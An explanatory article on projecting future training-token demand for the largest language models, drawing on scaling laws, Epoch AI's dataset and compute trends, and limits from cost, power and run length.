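# Projecting Future Training Token Demand from Compute Growth and Scaling Laws

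## What a forecast of training token demand estimates

Training token demand is the amount of text needed to train a large language model. Forecasters project it years ahead because developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them with more computation and more text. The supply of chips can grow much faster than the supply of text, so forecasters usually want to find the year in which a single model would need all the suitable text there is.

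The forecast estimates the size of the training set of the largest language model in a given year, not the total text used by the whole industry. Training on a web page doesn't use it up, so many companies can train on the same page, and a sum over all companies would count most pages many times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists three models in Meta's Llama 4 family with training sets of 30 trillion tokens each. These add up to 90 trillion, but Meta could have trained all three on the same 30 trillion.

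The "largest" model can mean the one trained with the most computation or the one trained on the most data. In Epoch's table, whose newest entries date from August 2025, Llama 4 Behemoth used the most computation and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B used about a tenth of the computation but more text, 36 trillion tokens. The table lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b without explanation, which is doubtful because it lists 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, published the same day. Starting a forecast from the largest training set instead of the largest training run could therefore raise the starting figure fivefold. Epoch's own forecasts use both starting points, one for each of its two projection methods.

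### Tokens, parameters and compute

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes. Before training, software splits text into tokens, usually one for a common word and several for a rare one. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule of thumb of 0.8 English words per token. Published figures often mix words and tokens. For instance, the text accompanying Epoch's table describes training sets in words, but some of the table's entries match the token counts in the developers' own papers. The resulting error is about a quarter, which is tolerable when training sets grow several-fold in a year or two.

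A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training is the process that sets their values. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). In a dense model, where every parameter takes part in processing every token, training costs roughly six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

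Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

The standard example is DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained it to test their theory of how to spend a compute budget, which they present in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It has 70 billion parameters, and they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens (about 1.1 trillion words), or 20 tokens per parameter. Training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

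All these numbers describe pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of ordinary text. Developers then train it further on conversations and on problems with checkable answers. Models generate much of the text used in this later training. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report from Epoch AI, predicts that training for reasoning will absorb more compute and, in effect, turn compute into data. If forecasters put a compute figure that includes these later stages into a pretraining formula, they will overestimate the number of tokens.

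Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on only 100 million distinct tokens. It reached a loss of about 3.35 on text it had not seen, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 3.5% for the correct token.

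A scaling law is an equation, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text or compute. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports, summarising earlier work, that the relation is usually a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their scaling law to more than 400 models. Forecasters can use such an equation to work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and the split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal.

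The demand for text depends heavily on how developers split compute between model size and training text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute budget, Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters, trained on more than four times as much text, and did better on nearly every test. For example, it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. So forecasting token demand from compute also requires an assumption about how developers will split that compute.

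### Dataset size and tokens processed

Dataset size is the number of distinct tokens in a training set. Our World in Data (2026) gives the example of a person learning to recognise birds from 100 different photographs, which make a dataset of 100 however often the learner goes back over them. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) likewise counts unique datapoints, and treats words as the datapoints for language.

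Unlike dataset size, the number of tokens processed includes repeats. One full pass through the training set is an epoch, and the number of tokens processed equals the number of distinct tokens times the number of epochs. A model trained for three epochs on a dataset of 100 trillion distinct tokens processes 300 trillion tokens.

A developer can also collect more text than it uses to train the model. Hoffmann and colleagues note that all the runs behind their analysis covered less than one full pass through the data. For Google's LaMDA, Epoch's table lists a training set of 1.6 trillion units, while Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion training tokens. The first number probably describes the text collected and the second the amount used in training, though neither source states this explicitly.

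The D in a scaling law stands for tokens processed, whereas records of past training sets are meant to count distinct text. The two counts are equal if the model processes each token once. Xu and colleagues expect developers to train on the same text repeatedly because compute is growing faster than the supply of text. In their experiments, the 2022 form of the scaling law fitted badly when text was repeated. It predicts the same penalty for having less text at every model size, but the penalty grew with the size of the model. Their models were tiny by industry standards (at most 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million distinct tokens), so the result is a reason for caution about the equation but doesn't provide a replacement for it at the scale of Llama 4.

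### The stock of text

Forecasts compare demand with the stock of text, the amount in existence that developers could train on, and the size of that stock depends on what the forecaster counts. Epoch's researchers count only public text written by humans. They leave out private messages because of legal obstacles and because rival companies hold them. In 2024 they also left out AI-generated text because it had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. The case for excluding AI-generated text has since weakened. By September 2025, Epoch expected synthetic data, along with images and video, to provide enough data for training runs through 2030 even if human text ran short.

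Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock excludes text too poor to train on and includes extra tokens to reflect the gain from repeating good text over several epochs. The estimate therefore implies fewer than 300 trillion distinct usable tokens, and the stock should be compared with a count of demand that includes useful repeats.

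When projected demand reaches the stock of human text, forecasters describe the stock as exhausted or fully used. Developers can then no longer give each new model more fresh human text than the last one had, though they can still train new models on the same text.

### Two ways to project demand

The first method, historical extrapolation, measures how fast the largest training sets have grown and extends that growth into the future. It requires no theory of why training sets grow and no forecast of chips or spending, but it assumes that the past trend will continue indefinitely, an assumption that Villalobos and colleagues themselves called naive. The growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch's published figures range from a little over 1.5x a year in 2022 to 3.7x a year in its later table.

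A compute-based projection uses hardware and spending to estimate how much compute the largest training run of each future year will have, then uses a scaling law to calculate how many tokens would make the best use of that compute. Under the law from the Chinchilla paper, tokens grow with the square root of compute, because model size and training text should increase in about equal proportion. A run with 100 times Chinchilla's compute would therefore have ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, or 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. Developers often train smaller models on more text than the law prescribes, because smaller models cost less to run once customers are using them. This practice is known as overtraining. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 200 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

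Epoch added the second method because it had doubts about the first. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) says the growth of training sets depended on "an abnormally large increase in compute in the past decade", so that growth may slow when compute growth does. The doubt seems right to me as far as it goes, but compute-based projections have their own weakness because they assume developers follow an equation that they keep departing from.

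### How the question arose

Before 2022, few people had reason to worry about the supply of training text. Under the scaling law then in use, published by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, most new compute should go into larger models. Ten times the compute called for 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens, so most of the largest models trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hoffmann and colleagues published a correction in March 2022, which calls for about 3.2 times the tokens for ten times the compute. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the old law implies about 3.5 times the tokens and the new one ten times.

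Later that year, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in a post titled "chinchilla's wild implications" that training data would soon become the bottleneck for large language models. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the post concluded that there was only enough high-quality text to train a compute-optimal model up to 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would have 112 billion parameters and need about 2.2 trillion training tokens. Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on far more, so either much more good text existed than the post estimated or developers learned to use worse text.

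In November 2022, Epoch AI published a paper estimating when training text would run out. For high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages, the median exhaustion date was mid-2024 by historical extrapolation and early 2024 by the compute-based projection. For low-quality text, a much larger stock, the medians were 2032 and 2040 respectively. From a poll of some of their team, the researchers estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, and they did not equate the exhaustion dates with the end of progress.

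The projection people now quote comes from the June 2024 version of the analysis. If trends continue, language models will make full use of the stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032, an 80% confidence interval that combines the two methods. For compute-optimal models, the date was 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The projected exhaustion of high-quality text moved from 2024 to perhaps 2028, mainly because the estimated stock grew from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. New research had shown that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections of books and papers, and that models could train on the same text several times without much harm. The dates are uncertain, since in under two years, changes in what counted as usable text moved the estimate by about four years, without any new way of measuring demand.

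### The order of work

A forecaster who wants to get from past records to a date goes through these steps:

1. Measure how fast the largest training sets have grown, and extend the trend. This alone completes a historical extrapolation of demand.
2. Project the compute of the largest training run in each future year, from trends in spending and hardware.
3. Convert that compute into tokens, on the assumption that developers choose the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter.
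4. Adjust the ratio for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token and so can process more tokens for the same compute.
5. Choose an overtraining factor, the number of times by which developers exceed the compute-optimal ratio. At fixed compute the tokens rise by its square root, so a factor of 100 means ten times the text.
6. Set the projected tokens against the effective stock and read off the year in which they meet.
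7. Compare the dates from the two methods, find out which assumptions drive them apart, and decide how much weight either date can bear.

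## Extrapolating past dataset sizes

A historical extrapolation starts with a set of language models whose dataset sizes and release dates are known. The forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size against date:

log₁₀ D = a + b × t

Here D is dataset size, t is the release date in years, a sets the height of the line and b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Dataset size grows by a factor of 10^b each year, so 0.38 OOM a year is about 2.4x. The forecaster then chooses a present dataset size and multiplies it by 10^b for each year ahead.

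Taking logarithms of dataset sizes turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. It also gives every model equal weight, however much data it was trained on. AdaRNN, a 2014 model that Epoch's table lists with 6,200 words, counts as much as Llama 3 with its 15 trillion tokens, so which models are included matters a lot.

### Epoch's 2024 projection

In the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues fitted the line to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. They found growth of 0.38 OOM a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.48 (1.9x to 3.0x a year). They started from about 10 trillion tokens, which gives this projection for year y:

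D(y) = 10 trillion × 10^(0.38 × (y − 2024))

The line passes a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) in 2029 and reaches about 1.9 quadrillion in 2030. The low end of the slope's interval gives about 420 trillion tokens in 2030, and the high end gives about 7.6 quadrillion. Uncertainty in the slope alone therefore produces an 18-fold range after six years.

The starting size of 10 trillion tokens is a judgement. Villalobos and colleagues put several recent models, including Google's PaLM 2, at roughly 4 trillion tokens each, while Databricks' DBRX was trained on 12 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Ten trillion is near the top of that range. At a growth rate of 0.38 OOM a year, starting from 15 trillion would make every later date about half a year earlier, and starting from 4 trillion would make it about a year later. These shifts are small compared with the effect of the growth rate.

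### Three published rates

Epoch has published three growth rates for language datasets, and each is much higher than the one before.

| Published | Growth, OOM a year | Yearly multiple | Models | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.28) | 1.7x | 79 | 1990–2022 |
| 2024 | 0.38 (0.27 to 0.48) | 2.4x | about 80 | 2010–2024 |
| Current data page | 0.57 | 3.7x | about 200 | 2010–2025 |

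The first and third rates both fall outside the 95% interval of the second. That interval reflects only the scatter of the chosen models around their trend line, not how the rate could change if someone chose different models.

An ordinary regression on all 199 models in Epoch AI's table, from September 2010 to August 2025, reproduces the 3.7x figure, giving growth of about 0.56 OOM a year. The rate therefore appears to describe all notable language models since 2010, not only the largest. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from an investment firm, shows nearly the same growth for Epoch's notable language models as of May 2025, at 260% a year, or 3.6x.

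Running the same regression on parts of the table shows how much the period and the selection matter.

| Models included from Epoch's table | Number | OOM a year | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 to December 2019 | 79 | 0.23 | 1.7x |
| September 2010 to June 2024 | 174 | 0.52 | 3.3x |
| September 2010 to August 2025 | 199 | 0.56 | 3.7x |
| January 2020 to August 2025 | 120 | 0.78 | 6.0x |
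| September 2010 to August 2025, at least a billion data points | 132 | 0.36 | 2.3x |

Between its 2022 and 2024 estimates, Epoch moved the start of the series from 1990 to 2010, dropping two decades in which notable models trained on very little text. In 2022, Epoch's researchers noticed that growth looked faster after 2014, but they had too few models to be confident. They also lacked the models of 2023 and 2024, which turned out to be far above the earlier trend line.

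The difference in period explains much less of the increase from 0.38 to 0.57, since both series begin in 2010. Ending the current table in June 2024, when Villalobos and colleagues published their revised analysis, lowers its rate only to 0.52. Most of the remaining gap must come from which models Epoch included, because the current table has 174 models up to that month and the 2024 paper used about 80. Dropping every model with fewer than a billion data points lowers the rate to 0.36, close to the 2024 paper's 0.38. This is a crude test because it also removes some real growth, but it suggests that the 2024 sample contained fewer of the small early models.

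The rules for entering the database may add to the effect. Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a guide to which models the database covers, a model can qualify as notable by having more than 5,000 citations, setting a new best result on a recognised test or costing over a million dollars to train. Epoch's 2022 rules had no cost criterion. A small model from 2017 could enter through a good test result, while a model from 2024 can enter because it was expensive, and expensive models usually have large training sets. This selection would steepen the line even if the largest training sets had grown no faster.

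Only 29 of the 199 models date from before 2017. Regression weights each point by the square of its distance from the average date, so those 29 carry about half the weight in setting the slope.

### All models or only the largest

The forecast concerns the largest training set of a future year, and a line through all notable models describes something else.

Researchers deliberately trained many models in the table on little text. Between 2015 and 2020, the table lists 22 models with dataset sizes matching one of two small standard corpora, the Penn Treebank (under a million words) and WikiText-2 (two million), which researchers used to compare model designs on equal terms. Of the 79 models from before 2020, 51 were trained on fewer than a billion data points, while the smallest dataset among the 33 models from 2024 and 2025 has 1.5 trillion.

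Part of the 3.7x growth comes from small experiments dropping out of the record. Google's translation system GNMT, listed with 390 billion data points in September 2016, was about 6,000 times above the fitted line for that date. Alibaba's Qwen3, with 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, was only about eight times above it. The typical notable model has been catching up with the largest, and that can't go on for long, because the typical model can't be larger than the largest. A forecaster who applies 3.7x to Llama 3 takes the slope from all models and the starting size from the leaders. This assumes that both groups grow at the same rate, but in this table the leaders grew more slowly.

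Measuring only the leaders gives lower rates, though the answer then depends on the start year:

- From GNMT in 2016 to Qwen3 in 2025, the leading dataset grew 92-fold, or 1.7x a year.
- From GPT-3 in May 2020 (370 billion) to Qwen3, it grew 97-fold in about five years, or 2.5x a year.

The two starting sizes are almost equal, although GPT-3 came nearly four years later. Growth among the leaders was slow in the late 2010s and fast after that.

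The switch from Gopher to Chinchilla in March 2022 caused the jump after 2020. It multiplied training tokens by nearly five at the same compute, a correction developers could make only once. Without it, training tokens would have grown about 1.9x a year from GPT-3 to Qwen3 instead of 2.5x. This estimate is rough because developers have since gone well past Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters and could go further.

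A regression that starts in 2020 gives 6.0x a year for all models, the highest rate in the table above, because it combines the disappearance of the small experiments with the Chinchilla correction. That rate is unsuitable for projecting to 2030. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, it would give almost 500,000 trillion.

The record of leading models since 2020 seems the best guide for forecasting the largest training set, and it supports growth of about 2.5x a year. That is close to the 2024 estimate of 0.38 OOM (2.4x) a year, so that estimate is easier to defend than the newer one of 0.57 OOM (3.7x), even though the newer one is based on more models.

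### Testing the rates against later models

Llama 3 came out in April 2024 with 15 trillion tokens. Extending that for two and a half years, to October 2026, shows how far apart the published rates are:

- 0.22 OOM a year gives about 53 trillion tokens.
- 0.38 OOM a year gives about 134 trillion.
- 3.7x a year gives about 400 trillion.

The highest figure is more than seven times the lowest. It is also larger than the whole effective stock of about 300 trillion.

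Models released after Llama 3 provide a check on the first part of these lines. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models used up to 18 trillion that September. In April 2025, Meta announced the Llama 4 models with 30 trillion, and Qwen3 followed that month with 36 trillion. At 3.7x a year, the largest dataset should have been about 58 trillion tokens by then. At the 2024 rate, it should have been about 37 trillion, very close to Qwen3's.

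The fit is partly luck, as the leading dataset had grown by only a fifth in the first five months. Not every later developer tried to set a new record. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used 16 trillion tokens, and Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5 used 23 trillion in August. By then the 3.7x line was at about 82 trillion, more than double the size of Qwen3's dataset. To return to the line by October 2026, a developer would have needed a dataset eleven times the size of Qwen3's within a year and a half.

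One entry in the table, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion, is above the 3.7x line. Whether the newest data support 2.4x or 3.7x therefore depends heavily on that one number, and judging it requires knowing where Epoch's numbers come from.

### Missing dataset sizes

Developers of the most expensive models mostly keep their dataset sizes secret. Epoch's table of language datasets has no Anthropic models, no Google models after PaLM 2 in May 2023, and no OpenAI models between GPT-4 and the gpt-oss models of August 2025. *Compute-intensive models*, an Epoch table from early 2025, gives a dataset size for only two of its top ten models, Llama 3.1-405B and ByteDance's Doubao-pro. Meta published the Llama figure, but the Doubao-pro figure is a speculative estimate.

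Data on the size of leading training sets since 2023 thus comes mostly from companies that publish their models' weights, such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If the closed companies used much more text, the extrapolation starts too low. If they began to pull ahead after 2023, the measured growth rate is also too low.

Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their regression because they lacked dataset sizes for them. To check that this mattered little, they took an estimated training compute of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for these models, assumed Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter and got about 13 trillion tokens, the same order of magnitude as the largest datasets on their list. The check is weak because it holds only if the companies followed the Chinchilla rule, and a developer may use ten times as many tokens per parameter, as Meta did with Llama 3. Epoch now estimates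 GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which under the same assumption gives only 8.4 trillion tokens.

GPT-4 nevertheless has an entry in the current table, at 4.9 trillion words. According to the notes in *Compute-intensive models*, this figure comes from secondhand reports, unconfirmed by OpenAI, that the model processed 13 trillion tokens. Epoch assumed two passes through the text and 0.75 words per token, which gives 13 trillion × 0.75 / 2 = 4.9 trillion. Epoch's 2024 paper instead treats the same 13 trillion as an inferred dataset size.

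Epoch's table also mixes units. Epoch converted the 9 trillion training tokens of Nvidia's Nemotron-4 into 6.75 trillion words, but entered Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion as tokens. If all the entries since mid-2024 were in tokens and all the earlier ones in words, the switch would add less than 0.01 OOM a year to the slope. The 400 million listed for OpenAI's image model CLIP is a count of captioned images.

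Epoch AI's guide to filling such gaps, *Estimation*, grades each record by how wrong it might be. A "confident" record should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 31, each at 90% confidence. The grade reflects the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so a speculative record can still have a reliable dataset size. Independent errors in many records largely average out in a regression, but an error in the starting size carries through the whole projection. At growth of 0.38 OOM a year, a starting size three times too high makes every projected date about 15 months too early.

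### Sizes inferred from compute

Epoch may have inferred some dataset sizes from the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, dividing a model's training compute (C) by six times its parameter count (N) to get the number of training tokens (D). This works well for a documented model. Epoch AI's *Records*, which explains the database's fields, estimates the compute of Meta's Llama 2-70B in two ways. The chips and hours Meta reported imply 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, while 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens imply 8.4 × 10²³. The hardware figure would give a dataset of 1.8 trillion tokens, against a true 2 trillion.

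But this gives the number of tokens processed. To work out the number of distinct tokens, Epoch would also need the number of passes over the data, which it has for only 809 of the 3,731 models in its database.

Forecasters compare historical extrapolation with compute-based projection partly to see whether two independent methods agree. When a historical dataset size was calculated from compute, the methods share an input, so their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right. Compute estimates can also be calculated from dataset sizes. For Doubao-pro, Epoch started from a report that ByteDance used about a tenth of 500 terabytes of text, converted this into 8.35 trillion tokens, and multiplied by six and by a speculative 500 billion parameters to get the training compute. A forecaster could then include that compute figure in a growth trend and use the trend to project tokens, so the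 projection would depend partly on the original token estimate.

### The entry for gpt-oss-120b

The 150-trillion-token dataset size for gpt-oss-120b seems to be inferred from compute. OpenAI's model card describes the text dataset used to train both gpt-oss models only as having "trillions of tokens". It reports that training took 2.1 million H100-hours (hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip) for the larger model and almost ten times fewer for the smaller one.

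Both are mixture-of-experts models, so the formula needs the active parameters, the ones used on each token. OpenAI gives these as 5.13 billion for gpt-oss-120b and 3.61 billion for gpt-oss-20b. Combining them with the compute in Epoch's table produces:

| Model | Compute in Epoch's table (FLOP) | Tokens implied by C / 6N | Tokens in Epoch's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 159 trillion | 150 trillion |
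| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10²³ | 25 trillion | 23 trillion |

Both entries are within 10% of the implied value. The model card describes one dataset for both models and gives no reason for one entry to be more than six times the other. Inferring the entries from compute would explain the difference, because the larger model used almost ten times the chip time but has only 1.4 times the active parameters. It is hard to think of another source for the 150 trillion figure.

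The compute estimate is uncertain by about a factor of two. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, and large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the maximum. At 40%, 2.1 million hours give about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers and 6 × 10²⁴ with 8-bit numbers, or roughly 97 trillion and 194 trillion tokens. If the 2.1 million hours also include later stages of training, the pretraining total is lower.

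Even if OpenAI did process 150 trillion tokens, the number of distinct tokens could be far smaller. With a dataset of 23 trillion tokens, for example, the larger model would have made between six and seven passes. The entry is therefore poor evidence that datasets have kept up with the 3.7x line.

Removing the model with an estimated 150 trillion training tokens barely changes the regression, since one model among 199 moves the slope by less than 0.01 OOM a year. The model matters much more as a starting point. At growth of 0.38 OOM a year, starting from 150 trillion tokens instead of Qwen3's 36 trillion would make every projected date about 20 months earlier. The historical projection would also depend on an estimate of chip time, which belongs to the compute-based method.

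## Projecting the compute of future training runs

A compute-based projection needs a value of C, the training compute of the largest run, for each future year. The simplest method, also used for dataset sizes, is to take the compute of the largest recent run and multiply it by an annual growth factor for each year ahead. A forecaster can check that growth factor against trends in the quantities that determine C. C equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip completes per second, times the length of the run in seconds. It also equals the money spent times the operations a dollar buys. If one of these quantities stops growing, C grows more slowly unless another grows faster to compensate.

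### The projection in Epoch's token forecast

Villalobos and colleagues took their compute forecast from a 2022 post by Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla at Epoch AI, which used data on more than a hundred milestone machine learning models dating back to 1952. Since about 2010, the compute used to train such models had doubled about every six months (4x a year). Before that, it had doubled about every 20 months (1.5x a year), roughly the pace of Moore's law. The projection assumes that growth will eventually return to the older rate around a "reversion date".

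The reason for expecting a slowdown is money. Compute gets cheaper much more slowly than 4x a year, so most of the growth has to come from larger budgets, and budgets can't outgrow the economy forever. The faster compute gets cheaper, the longer developers can keep up the 4x pace. The post considers three scenarios:

| Scenario | Time for compute to become ten times cheaper | How long 4x growth lasts after 2022 | Weight |
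|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | about 8 years | 75% |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | about 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | about 18 years | 5% |

The weights are the researchers' own best guesses, and the weighted average puts the reversion date around 2031.

The bearish scenario now looks too pessimistic about hardware. It implies that compute gets about 1.2x cheaper a year, but Epoch AI found that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. At that rate, compute would become ten times cheaper in just under six years, which is between the middle and bullish scenarios.

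Growth in the projection slows gradually. Each year's growth rate g* is a weighted geometric mean of the two historical rates:

g* = g_DL^w × g_M^(1 − w)

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 × (R − 2022)²))

Here g_DL is the exponential growth rate since 2010, g_M the Moore's law rate, t the year and R the reversion date. The weight w declines from 1 in 2022. The post describes w as one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives 0.61. The discrepancy makes little difference: with doubling times of 6 and 20 months, the blended growth at that date is 2.4x a year using 0.61 and 2.1x using one half.

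Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla simulated 10,000 paths, each with its own growth rates and reversion date. The annual growth in the table below is calculated from the medians of these paths.

| Year | Median compute of the largest run (FLOP) | Interval | Median growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ | |
| 2030 | 4.7 × 10²⁸ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.6x a year |
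| 2040 | 2.6 × 10³² | 1.9 × 10²⁹ to 5.1 × 10³⁴ | 2.4x a year |
| 2050 | 1.8 × 10³⁵ | 6.0 × 10³¹ to 7.2 × 10³⁸ | 1.9x a year |

Projected compute growth stays close to 4x a year until 2030, so the token forecast based on it follows the historical trend until about then and slows afterwards. The projection is very uncertain, with the top of the 2030 interval almost 600 times the bottom.

In a footnote, Villalobos and colleagues say that the projection includes scenarios in which spending on compute reaches 1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), or about a trillion dollars. But the 2022 formula does not cap spending at 1%, and they say explicitly that they do not forecast spending or the price of compute. Money affects the result only through the reversion date, so a forecaster who thinks 1% is too high would have to move that date. In a later forecast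 of how many models will exceed certain compute thresholds, Epoch AI instead made investment in the largest run an input, with conservative and aggressive values around the median.

The projection was too low for 2025. The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is six times the projected median for 2025 and more than three times the top of the interval. If the projection refers to January, half a year of growth would raise the top of the interval to about 2.6 × 10²⁶, still well below the estimate for Grok 4.

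### Measured growth of 4x to 5x a year

In 2024, Epoch AI remeasured the growth of training compute, using three times as many compute estimates as in its 2022 analysis. The growth rate depended on which models it counted.

| Models | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Models among the ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
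| The same, after a slowdown around 2018 | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

The 9.5x rate has the same problem as the 3.7x rate for datasets. It includes one-time growth, because language models started out small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. The rates for the leading models, between 4x and 5x, are more useful for projecting the largest run.

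The 4.2x rate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go. They used most of their compute to generate training data by simulating games. Including them lowers the recent growth rate to 3.3x, because the largest runs of 2017 are then much bigger. Language models trained with reinforcement learning raise the same question of whether to count compute used to generate training data.

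A simple way to check these growth rates is to extrapolate from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and compare the results with the compute of later models.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | From GPT-3 at 4x a year | From GPT-3 at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
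| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

All three models are between the two lines. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, growth averaged about 4.3x a year. Epoch AI now estimates 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4x to 6x. Over five years, growth of 5x a year gives three times as much projected compute as growth of 4x.

### Limits on money, power and chips

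*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that the amortised cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. This cost includes energy and the share of the hardware's value used up by the run. Epoch AI now reports growth of 3.5x a year. If a run costs $1 billion today, a comparable frontier run would cost $1 trillion in about eight years at the first rate and five and a half at the second. Either rate would therefore reach the 1% of world output mentioned above within a decade.

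A separate study by Epoch AI in 2024 asked whether compute could physically keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. For each constraint, it estimated the largest run that would be possible:

| Constraint | Supply assumed by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
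|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data through the model | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is likely to be the first of these to limit training. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. The study projects that chips will become about four times more energy-efficient by 2030, that 8-bit arithmetic will double efficiency again, and that runs will last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to roughly 200 times Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts. According to the study, a single 5-gigawatt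 campus could power the run if training lasted more than 300 days.

A forecaster who wants to know when text will run out should leave the data row out of the compute forecast. If a data shortage has already lowered that forecast, projected token demand will be too low, and comparing it with the stock of text becomes circular.

### How long a run can last

According to Epoch AI, the training time of frontier language models has also grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because a developer that starts later can use better algorithms and chips.

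The limit follows from a simple calculation. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. A run of length T years has to start T years before that date, with the algorithms and hardware available at the time. If these improve at a combined exponential rate g, the useful training is proportional to:

T × e^(−g × T)

For a training run that must end by a fixed date, effective compute is largest when the run's length T is 1/g, where g is the combined yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance. If algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35x, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch's median estimate. Epoch's interval is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. On current trends, the longest runs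 will reach this limit in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

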